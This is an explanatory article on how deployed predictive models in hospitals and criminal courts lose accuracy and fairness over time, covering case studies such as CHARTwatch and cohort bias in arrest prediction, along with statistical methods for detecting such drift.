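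Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports 26% fewer unanticipated deaths after the tool's launch. The non-randomised study behind that figure, by Verma and colleagues, compared 13,649 general medical admissions before and after the launch, and used 8,470 admissions to specialist wards without alerts to check for changes elsewhere in the hospital, according to the review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*.

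Michael Colacci and colleagues at the hospital then asked whether the benefits were shared equally. In their 2025 evaluation in *JAMIA Open*, they grouped patients by age, sex, homelessness, and their neighbourhood's material resources and share of racialised or newcomer residents. They worked out which patients the model would have flagged before its launch and compared their care and outcomes with those of patients flagged afterwards, weighting the data to make patients in the two periods similar.

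Sensitivity was similar across all these groups. Specificity was lower among the oldest patients, who therefore had more false alarms, but did not differ meaningfully by sex, homelessness or neighbourhood. Deaths in hospital, excluding patients in palliative care, fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, but the change was not significant within any single group after adjustment for the number of comparisons.

The largest difference between groups was in new code status orders, which record whether a patient wants resuscitation. The share of homeless patients with a new order rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, while the share of other patients did not change significantly. The response procedure calls for conversations about the goals of care, which homeless patients may have missed before. The order can record a wish for full treatment or for none, so the increase alone doesn't show that care improved. Measuring fairness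 gaps in the model's predictions would not have shown that introducing the model changed care so much for one group.

CHARTwatch's record is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about fairness drift. The evaluation compared two periods instead of tracking gaps between groups each quarter, and it ended in mid-2022. It also excluded patients with COVID-19 or influenza, which removed the most obvious source of change. The hospital had no reliable data on individual patients' race, so the evaluation used neighbourhood as a proxy. A model could perform worse for Black patients across the city without performing differently between neighbourhoods.

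### Predicting arrest for a later generation

Courts and prisons use risk assessment instruments to estimate the chance that someone will be arrested again or miss a court date. Some are simple scoring sheets and others are machine-learning models. They predict outcomes years ahead, so their forecasts have more time to go out of date than those of a hospital model that predicts the next 30 days.

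In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (2023), Montana, Nagin and colleagues tested how well arrest predictions carry over to people born later. They matched data on 1,057 participants in a study that has followed Chicago children since the mid-1990s to Illinois arrest records up to 2020. They trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s.

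One model was a logistic regression with six classic risk factors: sex, race, self-control, family poverty, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. Another was a lasso regression, which shrinks the weights of less useful inputs, with 35 factors. To measure calibration, the researchers fitted the line

share arrested = b · predicted probability

A well-calibrated model has a slope b of 1. With a slope of 0.53, predictions average 1 / 0.53 = 1.89 times the true rate, an overprediction of 89%.

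| | AUC, older group | AUC, younger group | Slope, older group | Slope, younger group | Overprediction, younger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six factors | 0.726 | 0.669 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 89% |
| 35 factors | 0.730 | 0.712 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 56% |

Young people given a predicted risk of 40% had an actual risk of about 21% when the prediction came from the first model and 26% when it came from the second. Montana and colleagues call this systematic error cohort bias. Random forests and another form of regression gave similar results.

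Robert Sampson, a Harvard sociologist and co-author of the study, has published two figures for the overprediction it found. He gives nearly 90% in *What We Get Wrong About Crime, Character, and Responsibility*, a summary of his 2026 book *Marked by Time*, and more than 50% in an essay in Vital City. Both are correct, since the first describes the model with six factors and the second fits either model. The larger figure is less representative for a developer with richer data.

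The 35-factor model's AUC hardly fell, so a check of AUC alone would have shown little wrong, but the ranking of individuals had changed too. Montana and colleagues trained new models on the younger group and compared the quarter of people that the old and new models each ranked as most at risk. On average, only 53% of the people in one model's top quarter were also in the other's, compared with 25% by chance. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the small sample, because two models trained on different people from the same generation would also disagree. Models built with different methods on the older group had overlaps of 65% to 98%, but they shared their training data.

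#### More than a lower arrest rate

Arrests in Chicago fell steeply over this period. The simplest explanation would be label shift, in which arrest becomes rarer but the people arrested have the same mix of risk factors as before. A model would then be easy to repair, because label shift multiplies everyone's odds of arrest by the same factor. This would change the intercept of a logistic regression but not the weights of the risk factors.

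The intercept fell from −0.77 to −1.70, which multiplies the odds of arrest by about 0.4, but some weights changed too. Having a first-generation immigrant caregiver lowered the predicted risk in the older group (−0.50) and raised it in the younger one (+0.45). The weight for a single caregiver rose from 0.16 to 0.68, while the weights for being male and for low self-control barely changed. This is concept shift, and correcting the intercept would not fully fix the model. Which weights changed depended on the other factors in the model, so the individual figures are less reliable than the overall finding that the weights were unstable.

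A predictor can keep the same weight across generations and still mislead about absolute risk. Low self-control predicted arrest equally well in both generations, but according to Sampson, people from the 1980s generation with high self-control had the same arrest rate at age 20 as people from the 1990s generation with low self-control. A court that treated low self-control as a sign of high absolute risk in the later generation would have been relying on the earlier generation's arrest rates.

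Adding arrests at ages 17 and 18 as a factor in predicting arrests from 19 to 24 only partly reduced the overprediction, to 67% in the smaller model and 35% in the larger. Neither adding neighbourhood data from the census nor leaving out drug arrests made a difference.

#### Overprediction in every racial group

The overprediction appeared in all three racial groups. With six factors, it was 122% for White and other participants, the smallest group, and 67% and 104% for Black and Latino participants. With 35 factors, it ranged from 43% to 79%. Montana and colleagues conclude that cohort bias is distinct from racial bias. *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021), an earlier study by the same team, likewise found no significant interaction between generation and race or gender.

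Cohort bias is distinct from racial bias, but it can still harm racial equality. The group with the larger percentage error can have the smaller error in percentage points. Suppose an old model predicts a 60% risk for a group whose true risk is 36%, and a 30% risk for another whose true risk is 13.5%. It overpredicts by 67% (24 points) in the first group and 122% (16.5 points) in the second. If a judge detains people whose predicted risk is above a fixed threshold, either group could be harmed more, depending on the threshold. Sampson also reports that arrest rates fell most for poor Black youth, so an outdated model could overstate their risk by an especially wide margin.

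The study is limited because the researchers built the models themselves, as Davis and colleagues did, and no court used them. The participants were also a sample of Chicago's children, while courts assess people who have already been arrested. Montana and colleagues expect cohort bias in that group too but leave the test to later work. An old instrument also won't always overestimate risk. Arrest trends in many places have since flattened or reversed, and a model trained in a quiet period would underestimate risk in a more violent one.

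### Pretrial tools that nobody updated

Montana and colleagues recommend updating instruments often, and note that ten or more than 15 years commonly pass between updates. They give the example of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency, which from 2003 interviewed people after arrest about their community ties and combined this information with their criminal records. Judges and lawyers received the resulting recommendation for or against release on a sheet of paper in their case files (ideas42, 2021). Siddiqi (2004), in *CJAs New Release-Recommendation System*, had checked the system on arrests from 2001.

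Sampson says in Vital City that the city's instruments went unchanged for nearly two decades. In the agency's own report, *CJA's Updated Release Assessment*, Peterson (2020) gives a slightly shorter period of 16 years, from the launch to the replacement in November 2019, and says the agency used more recent data to improve accuracy.

It is unclear how much harm the delay did. The agency did evaluate the old tool. *Evaluation of CJA's New Release-Recommendation System* (Siddiqi, 2007) compared data from before and after the tool's introduction and found consistent scores, risk categories and rates of missed court dates, but it covers only the early years. The tool also predicted whether people would return to court, not whether police would arrest them, so the Chicago figure of nearly 90% can't be applied to New York. The case is good evidence that a large city can leave an instrument unchanged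 through rapid social change, but much weaker evidence about how many people the tool wrongly kept in jail.

An updated tool may still have a limited effect on decisions. Data Collaborative for Justice (2025) found that from 2021 to 2023, the new assessment recommended release without bail or supervision for 88% of people and for 79% of those charged with a violent felony. Judges granted such release in only 25% of violent felony cases. Kitzmiller and Gewirtz (2025) have since validated the tool for the agency in *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment*.

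Regular reviews don't guarantee equal performance across groups. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the US Department of Justice to review PATTERN, its tool for predicting whether people will reoffend after prison, every year. The fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), found that PATTERN was accurate across five racial and ethnic groups but still overpredicted general reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to White people.

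Updating a model also involves a delay. A model that predicts arrests up to age 24 from information at age 17 can learn only from people who have already reached 24. Even if a court retrained it every year, the youngest people in its training data would be at least seven years older than the 17-year-olds it assessed. The two generations in Montana and colleagues' study were 6 to 17 years apart. A shorter forecast reduces the delay, but Montana and colleagues still found overprediction when they predicted only arrests between ages 22 and 24. They also suggest giving recent records more weight in training, which they did not test, and adding measures of the social conditions that affect a whole generation. The neighbourhood census data they tried for that purpose did not reduce the overprediction.

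### Treatment, policing and small numbers

#### When a prediction changes the outcome

Once a hospital acts on a model's predictions, its records no longer show what would have happened otherwise, so the model appears less accurate as treatment becomes more effective. Suppose 100 patients on a ward would deteriorate without help. The model flags 70 of them, so its true sensitivity is 70%. If staff save 10% of the flagged patients, 93 patients deteriorate, 63 of them flagged, and measured sensitivity is 68%. If staff save half, 65 deteriorate, 35 of them flagged, and measured sensitivity is 54%.

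This can create or reverse a fairness gap. If staff save half the flagged patients in group A but only 10% in group B, the model's recorded sensitivity is 54% for group A and 68% for group B. An auditor would conclude that the model performs worse for group A, although it detects at-risk patients equally well in both groups and group B is receiving less effective care.

Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, estimated how much CHARTwatch's alerts change the data later used to retrain it. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the 100 consecutive alerts reviewed, and agreement was associated with further action. These findings most closely matched a scenario in which an alert averts a bad outcome for 10% of the patients who would otherwise have had one. In simulations, each retraining on data changed by the alerts altered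 the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up when retraining was repeated.

Researchers tried to reduce this bias by dropping patients who had an alert and no bad outcome, since the alert might have saved them. This may help, but some of those alerts were false alarms. The only flagged patients left in the retraining data are then those who did badly, which could push the retrained model's predictions too high.

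Courts have a related problem because detained people can't miss a court date. Judges released only a quarter of people charged with violent felonies without conditions, so the records contain little evidence of how the rest would have behaved under such release. If judges are more cautious with one group, the people they release from that group will be unusually low-risk, and the tool may seem to overpredict the group's risk.

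#### Arrest is not crime

An arrest requires both an offence, or the suspicion of one, and a decision by the police. Leaving out wrongful arrests, and counting at most one offence per person,

P(arrest) = P(offence) · P(arrest | offence)

A model trained on arrests can't separate offending from policing. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups commit an offence, and police arrest 30% of offenders in group A and 60% in group B. A calibrated model will predict an arrest risk of 6% for group A and 12% for group B. If police then start arresting 30% of offenders in both groups, the model's prediction for group B will be twice the actual arrest rate, even though offending hasn't changed. A fairness gap measured against arrests would therefore appear when policing became fairer.

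Policing in Chicago changed a great deal. According to Sampson, drug arrests fell by about 90% between the mid-1990s and 2021, and arrests for public disorder by nearly 100%. He attributes the fall in arrests for violent and property crime mainly to changes in behaviour. Montana and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which policing and behaviour contributed about equally to the differences between generations. So the overprediction arose partly because young people committed fewer crimes and partly because police stopped arresting them for some conduct. The consequences for a defendant are similar either way, but a court that wants to know how dangerous people are would need a measure of crime other than arrests.

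#### Wide intervals

Some groups have few deaths even in a dataset of 1.7 million operations. The 2013 test records included about 2,600 operations on women. The overall death rate of 1.1% would imply about 28 deaths among them, but the actual number was probably lower because women died less often than men. Davis and colleagues estimated that the mortality model's sensitivity was 8.6 percentage points higher for women, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.5 points lower to 21.5 points higher. The lack of a significant difference is therefore not evidence that the model detected deaths equally well in both sexes.

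The same caution applies to CHARTwatch, where deaths fell overall but no single group had a significant fall in mortality. There were also too few deaths and transfers to study combined groups such as older homeless women. Montana and colleagues had 242 White and other participants, divided between two generations, so their largest overprediction figure comes from the fewest people.

The width of these intervals depends mainly on the number of events, not the number of patients. In later years, the veterans' hospitals performed about 3,700 operations on women per quarter, with fewer than 40 deaths. Pooling four quarters would roughly halve the interval, but it would also average a gap that opened in the autumn with three earlier quarters that had no gap.

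## Methods for detecting a decline after deployment

Pooling a year of records makes an estimate of a model's performance more precise, but it can hide a decline that began last month. Any method of monitoring a deployed model has to balance precision against how quickly it detects a decline, and the choice of method depends on when outcomes become known. A hospital learns within about a month whether a patient has returned, while a court may wait years to learn whether police arrested someone again. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes between monitoring performance, which requires the true outcomes (called labels in machine learning), and monitoring inputs or outputs, which doesn't.

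### Rolling windows

The simplest monitor tracks a model's average error rate over the latest few months, updating it as outcomes arrive. Suppose a hospital discharges 400 patients a month, and its readmission model is wrong for 20% of them. After the fourth month, the true error rate rises to 23.5%. The last column of the table is for the control chart described below.

| Month | Error rate | Three-month average | Cumulative sum |
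|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | | 0 |
| 2 | 21% | | 0 |
| 3 | 19% | 20.0% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 20.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 20.7% | 2 |
| 6 | 24% | 22.3% | 5 |
| 7 | 23% | 23.3% | 7 |
| 8 | 24% | 23.7% | 10 |

A single month's figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 24% in month 8 is weak evidence of a decline. Averaging all eight months reduces the standard error to 0.7 points, but the resulting 21.8% underestimates the current rate because half the records predate the change.

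Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, express this tradeoff as a bound. For a window of the latest k periods,

|window average − current error| ≤ φ(k) + ψ(k)

where φ(k) is the largest difference between the current error rate and the rate in any period in the window, and ψ(k) allows for sampling noise. Longer windows reduce ψ but can increase φ. If the error rate drifts steadily, the best window length is proportional to the speed of drift to the power −2/3, so drift that is eight times as fast calls for a window a quarter as long.

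Nobody knows φ in advance, so Han and colleagues estimate it by comparing each window's average with that of every shorter window. If two averages differ by more than their combined noise allowances, the excess suggests that the longer window contains outdated records. Their algorithm chooses the window with the smallest sum of excess and noise allowance.

Suppose the noise allowance in the example is two standard errors and the candidate windows are one, four and eight months. The eight-month average is 21.8% ± 1.5 and the four-month average is 23.5% ± 2.1. Noise could explain the difference, so the algorithm keeps all eight months and underestimates the current error. If a hospital network with 4,000 discharges a month had the same percentages, the allowances would shrink to about 0.5 and 0.7 points. The difference would exceed them, so the algorithm would choose four months.

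The error of the algorithm's estimate is provably within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the best window's. In their experiments on real data, Han and colleagues used the algorithm to choose between models, not to estimate one model's performance. The models it chose for predicting apartment prices in Dubai had a mean squared error of 0.071, compared with 0.069 for the best fixed window (four months) and 0.095 for the longest. The adaptive window is therefore mainly useful when a team doesn't know which fixed window to choose.

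A team may also need a minimum window size to update a model. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of hospital patients with COVID-19, used the latest 2,000 patients to recalibrate or retrain its model, because smaller samples could not support some types of model.

### Control charts, ADWIN and calibration curves

A control chart raises an alarm when a measure moves outside set limits. If the limits are three standard deviations from the usual value, the hospital's chart needs a monthly error rate above 26% and never raises an alarm in the example. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at detecting small, lasting changes because it adds up the deviations:

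S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + m_i − μ − k)

Here m_i is the latest error rate, μ is the usual rate and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. With μ = 20 and k = 1, month 5 adds 23 − 20 − 1 = 2 to the sum, and month 6 adds 3. The sum reaches 10 in month 8. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) sets the alarm threshold at four standard deviations, which is 8 points in this example, so the alarm comes at the end of the fourth month after the change.

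Two measures describe how well such a monitor works. The false-alarm rate is how often the monitor signals a change when there is none, and the detection delay is the time or number of cases between a real change and the alarm. Raising k or the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but lengthens the delay. A hospital can also run a separate chart for each group, as Kundu and colleagues propose.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, chooses its own window. It keeps adding new cases and repeatedly tries splitting the window into an older part and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than a limit ε, it signals drift and drops the older cases. One version of the limit is

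ε = √(2vL / m) + 2L / (3m)

where v is the variance of the errors in the window, 1/m = 1/n_old + 1/n_new, and L = ln(2n/δ) for n cases and a tolerance δ for false alarms.

With δ = 5%, splitting the eight months in half gives m = 800 and a limit of 8 points. The actual difference is 3.5 points, so ADWIN does not signal drift. For the network with 4,000 discharges a month, the same split has a limit of 2.6 points, and a split after month 4 would have signalled drift by the end of month 6. ADWIN is slower than the CUSUM chart at the smaller hospital because it must limit false alarms across many possible splits and does not assume a usual error rate. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* notes that if a fixed window is used instead, a large one may miss rapid changes and a small one may miss gradual changes.

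Error rates can stay the same while predicted probabilities become misleading. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models for predicting kidney injury, which continued to rank patients well for nine years while their calibration deteriorated. A dynamic calibration curve monitors this by estimating how the true risk r currently relates to the predicted risk p:

logit(r) = a + b · logit(p)

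where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The curve starts at a = 0 and b = 1, which means perfect calibration. After each outcome y, it moves slightly in the direction of the error:

a ← a + η(y − r)

b ← b + η(y − r) · logit(p)

Suppose the step size η is 0.05 and a patient with a predicted risk of 20% returns. Then a rises to 0.04, b falls to 0.945, and the curve gives patients with a 20% prediction a risk of 21.9%. If the model is well calibrated, four of these patients do not return for each one who does, and their small downward steps roughly cancel the upward one. If more than one in five return, the curve keeps moving away from the predictions. ADWIN can then monitor the distance between the curve's risk r and the predicted risk p and signal when it grows.

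### Repeated checks and false alarms

An ordinary significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the hospital runs it once. If it tests a new batch of patients every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%, even if the model's performance never changes. If it instead adds each week's patients to the earlier ones and tests them all together, the chance still grows, but more slowly because the tests depend on each other.

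Repeatedly testing a deployed model for a decline raises the chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this on simulated data with a standard test designed to have a 10% false alarm rate. The test met that target when run once, but quickly exceeded it when rerun as data arrived. Dividing the permitted error among all the planned checks keeps the overall false alarm rate within the target, but makes real declines harder to detect.

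Their sequential test uses confidence bounds that hold at every moment simultaneously. It raises an alarm when

L_t > U_0 + ε_tol

where L_t is a lower bound on the error rate since deployment, U_0 is an upper bound on the error rate before deployment, and ε_tol is the increase that the hospital will tolerate. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most a chosen δ, however often anyone checks.

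Suppose the error rate before deployment is 20%, with an upper bound of 22.5%, and the hospital tolerates an increase of 5 points. The test raises an alarm only when the lower confidence bound on the error rate after deployment exceeds 27.5%. The rise to 23.5% in the example would count as harmless. To detect a rise of that size, the hospital needs a smaller tolerance and data from more patients.

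When conditions keep changing, L_t applies to the average error over the whole period since deployment, so a long period of good performance can delay an alarm. If the error rate is 20% for two years and then jumps to 40%, the average takes more than 14 months to pass 27.5%, even without sampling noise. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a version that avoids this delay by starting a new test at every time point. Its guarantee is weaker because it limits how often false alarms occur on average but not the chance of ever having one. Larger declines take less time to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) reports that the expected delay of a similar method varies inversely with the increase in error.

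*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of sequential test, called a conformal test martingale. For each new case with a known outcome, the method calculates p, the share of reference cases with a prediction error at least as large. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A simple version keeps a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 − p after each case. When nothing has changed, this factor averages 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. After a harmful change, small values of p become common and raise the score. Fourteen cases in a row with p = 0.1 would raise it from 1 to 111.

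An ordinary martingale can raise an alarm over a harmless change in the mix of patients. Prinster and colleagues therefore weight the reference cases to resemble the new ones. They also use a second martingale that monitors only the inputs, to help identify the cause of an alarm. If both martingales raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the weighted one does, the relation between inputs and outcome has probably changed.

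The researchers compared the methods on three real datasets to which they had added a concept shift. The table gives the average number of cases between the change and the alarm. In the columns for a single test, the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 1%. In the columns for change detection, false alarms were at least 20,000 cases apart on average.

| Data | Weighted martingale, single test | Podkopaev and Ramdas, single test | Weighted martingale, change detection | Podkopaev and Ramdas, change detection |
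|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

At 400 discharges a month, collecting 116 cases would take about nine days and collecting 537 about 40 days, plus the 30 days needed to learn each outcome. The martingale's advantage mostly disappears in the version for change detection. Unweighted martingales were as fast as weighted ones, so the benefit of weighting is fewer unnecessary alarms. In a test with a harmless change in the medical spending data, the unweighted martingale raised an alarm and the weighted one did not.

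### When only a few outcomes are known

A hospital may learn only some true outcomes quickly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines a few true outcomes with many predictions from a second model.

Suppose staff telephone 100 randomly chosen patients to ask whether they returned to any hospital, and a second model guesses the outcomes of these patients and 1,500 others. The readmission model's error rate measured against the guesses is 15% among the 1,500 patients and 16% among the 100. Its error rate among the 100 is 24% when measured against their true outcomes. Using the guesses therefore makes the error rate 8 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 15% + 8 = 23%. This correction makes the estimate unbiased even if the second model is poor, but a better model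 makes it more precise. The patients with known outcomes must come from the same period and population as the others, because outcomes from last month can't correct guesses about patients whose circumstances have changed since.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one true outcome and 15 guesses per time step:

| Task | Error passes the limit | Alarm with true outcomes and guesses | Alarm with true outcomes only |
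|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Monitoring a language model given harder questions | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

The guesses shortened the delay by 20% for images and 12% for the language model. With the language model, the false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target. When the researchers also adjusted the weight of the guesses, the alarm came at step 509 with the weakest second model and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. A monitor that used no true outcomes raised no alarm on the images during the experiment.

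### Tests for changed inputs

A hospital can test whether its new patients differ from earlier ones without outcome data. For a numerical input such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of two samples. If 30% of last year's patients and 18% of this year's are under 60, and no other age gives a larger difference, the statistic is 0.12. With 1,000 patients in each sample, a statistic above about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level. With 100,000 in each, the threshold falls to about 0.006, so a large hospital system may get alarms for trivial changes.

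This kind of alarm does not always mean that a model has become less accurate. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model whose patients become slightly younger. If the training data included many young adults and their risk is easy to predict, the model may perform better than before. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that treating every shift as a deterioration leads to unnecessary retraining.

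It is also hard to judge by eye which changes will harm a model's performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits by blurring them, drawing a zigzag over them or moving the digit. Moving the digit looks the least harmful, but it was the only change that consistently raised a simple network's error rate by more than the tolerated 10 points.

A model's performance can also decline without triggering an alarm. For example, a home-visit programme can halve the risk for patients with certain records without changing which patients arrive, so a test of the inputs would not detect the change. Testing each input separately can also miss a change in the relationship between them. The distributions of age and kidney function can both stay the same while kidney disease becomes more common among younger patients and less common among older ones.

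A hospital can also monitor a model's outputs, such as the share of patients flagged or the average predicted risk. If an outside company runs a language model, the hospital can repeat a fixed set of questions over time, since the company may change the model. Guan and colleagues cite an older study in which GPT-4 gave different answers to 25.5% of the questions on a radiology examination when researchers repeated it several months later. Random variation may explain some of these differences, so a hospital should also repeat the questions on the same day for comparison.

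### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A model's predicted probabilities imply an estimate of its own accuracy. A flag is correct with probability p, and the absence of a flag is correct with probability 1 − p. Suppose the readmission model flags 250 of 1,000 patients, with an average predicted risk of 28.8%, and the other 750 have an average predicted risk of 5.1%. The expected number of correct classifications is

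250 × 0.288 + 750 × 0.949 ≈ 784

so the estimated accuracy is 78.4%. This works under covariate shift if the predicted probability is correct for every kind of record. Calibration on average isn't enough, because errors that cancelled out in the old mix of patients may not cancel out in the new one.

If a new programme halves the true risk of the flagged patients, 36 of them return instead of 72, so accuracy falls to 74.8% and positive predictive value falls from 29% to 14%. The records and predictions are unchanged, so the accuracy estimated from the model's confidence is still 78.4%.

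Another approach estimates error from how often models disagree. If two models each have an error rate e on a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently, they disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of cases. A disagreement rate of 32% then implies an error rate of 20%, and a rise to 42% implies 30%. Independence is hard to achieve, because models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. After the new programme starts, for example, two models trained on older records could both overestimate the same patients' risk and agree as often as before, even though both had become less accurate.

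Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present D3M, a method that uses disagreement between models to decide when to raise an alarm. They tested it on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital records from internal medicine, and report low false-alarm rates when a shift did no harm. They also derive how many cases D3M needs to detect harmful shifts reliably.

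No method without labels can detect concept shift in general unless it assumes something about how inputs and outcomes are connected. Two hospitals could have identical patient records even though only one has the new programme. Any calculation that uses only the records and the model's predictions would give the same answer for both, although the model's accuracy differs. Asiaee and Aryan's formula, for instance, can recover a new readmission rate from the share of patients flagged, but only under label shift. Zhang and colleagues note that the guarantees of label-free monitors depend on assumptions about calibration that are difficult to check. The hospital could test such assumptions with even a small random sample of outcomes.

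### Dividing a decline between its causes

Once outcomes show that performance has fallen, a hospital can estimate how much of the fall comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and outcome. Let e(x) be the model's error rate for records of type x. The change in overall error is

Σ [P_new(x) − P_old(x)] · e_old(x) + Σ P_new(x) · [e_new(x) − e_old(x)]

The first sum is the effect of the new mix of records, and the second is the effect of the new error rates within each type. Suppose there are two types of patient:

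| | Share before | Share after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 80% | 60% | 15% | 15% |
| Complex cases | 20% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 20% | 29% |

With the new mix and the old error rates, overall error would be 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 40% = 25%. The new mix therefore accounts for 5 of the 9 points, and the higher error rate among complex cases accounts for the other 4. This split depends on the order of the calculation. If the higher error rate is applied first, while only 20% of cases are complex, it accounts for 2 points and the mix accounts for 7. A hospital should report both splits, or their average, if the choice affects its decision.

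Real records have too many combinations of inputs for such a table. Instead, the hospital can apply importance weighting to its old labelled records and recalculate the old error rate for the new mix of patients. This fails for kinds of patients who were absent from the old data. An unrecorded change, such as more severe illness among patients with the same records, also looks like a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

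If a change in the mix of inputs caused the decline, the hospital can retrain the model with more records of the cases that have become common, or give those records more weight. This may not help if complex cases are harder to predict from the existing inputs, because the model then needs more informative ones. The temporal transfer ratio, which compares the old model with a newly trained one, helps distinguish these situations.

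If the relation between the model's inputs and readmission has changed, the hospital needs recent outcomes, because more old records won't help. Recalibration may be enough if the model still ranks patients correctly by risk, but retraining is necessary if it doesn't. The hospital should first check whether its own response to the predictions caused the change. If its calls to high-risk patients are preventing readmissions, a retrained model could rate those patients as low risk, and the calls would stop.

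Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested an automatic rule for choosing a response, using 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. Each year, the rule measures how much the inputs have changed:

- If the change is small, it does nothing.
- If the change is moderate, it recalibrates the model, but only if calibration has become poor.
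- If the change is large, it retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if calibration or AUC has become poor.

The selected version of the rule cost about 73% less than retraining every year, with a modest loss in AUC. It also made AUC and calibration steadier from year to year, although the measure of steadiness penalises improvements as well as declines. The researchers assumed the costs, setting retraining at five times the cost of recalibration. They also chose the thresholds using the same years on which they evaluated the rule, so the saving could be smaller in future years.

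A more serious weakness is that the rule checks the inputs first, so it does nothing after a pure concept shift, even when that year's outcomes show that calibration has failed. A lender or hospital that already has the outcomes could avoid this by checking performance first and using the change in inputs only to help explain a decline.

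## Methods for monitoring fairness by group

A hospital can run any of these monitors separately for each group, but each one then has less data to work with. For sensitivity, what counts is the number of true cases. To detect a fall in sensitivity from a known baseline p₀ to p₁, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a test needs about

n = [1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

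true cases. A fall from 80% to 70% takes about 137. If 1% of surgical patients die, the hospital needs 13,700 operations to get 137 deaths. The veterans' hospitals averaged about 40,000 operations a quarter, 9% of them on women. The table shows how long they would need to collect data in each situation.

| What the test must detect | Deaths needed | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall from 80% to 70% | 137 | 0.4 quarters | 3.8 quarters |
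| The same, correcting for 20 tests | 255 | 0.7 quarters | 7.1 quarters |
| The same, with a baseline estimated from equally many deaths | 294 in each period | 0.8 quarters | 8.2 quarters |
| Fall from 80% to 75% | 528 | 1.5 quarters | 14.7 quarters |

These times assume that men and women die at the same rate. But women died less often, and at a rate of 0.7% the first test would take 5.4 quarters.

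False alarms are much quicker to measure, because nearly everyone survives. Detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 20% to 30% requires data from 137 survivors, and these hospitals operate on that many women in four days. Monitoring can therefore measure women's false alarms precisely while providing almost no information about missed deaths.

### Pooling and borrowing data

The simplest remedy is to pool several quarters, but this makes a recent decline look smaller. If sensitivity among women falls from 80% to 70% halfway through a year, the yearly figure is 75%, and detecting a fall from 80% to 75% requires a sample of 528 deaths.

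Another remedy is to borrow strength from other groups by pulling a small group's estimate towards the overall rate:

estimate = w · (group's rate) + (1 − w) · (overall rate), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's rate and τ is the typical size of true differences between groups. Suppose the model flagged 22 of the 36 women who died in one quarter (61%), with a standard error of 8 points, while overall sensitivity is 80%. If τ is 5 points, the weight w on the women's own rate is 0.28, and the estimate for women is 75%. Estimates adjusted this way are usually more accurate than the raw rates when a hospital compares many groups. But if the model really has begun to fail for women, the adjustment hides most of the decline.

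Hospitals can also combine their records. Davis, Walsh and Matheny suggest that small organisations explore shared monitoring through health information exchanges. Ten similar hospitals would collect 137 cases ten times as fast as one hospital, but a failure at one of them would move the combined figure by only a tenth as much as it would move that hospital's own figure.

### Auditing by betting

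Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, apply the idea behind martingale tests of overall error to the difference between two groups. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model treats the groups differently. To audit sensitivity, the auditor takes one readmitted patient from each group at a time and multiplies the gambler's wealth by

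1 + λ · (Ŷ_A − Ŷ_B)

where Ŷ is 1 if the model flagged the patient and 0 if it did not. The auditor sets the stake λ from earlier pairs only. With λ = 0.5, wealth grows by half when the model flagged only the group A patient, halves when it flagged only the group B patient and otherwise stays the same.

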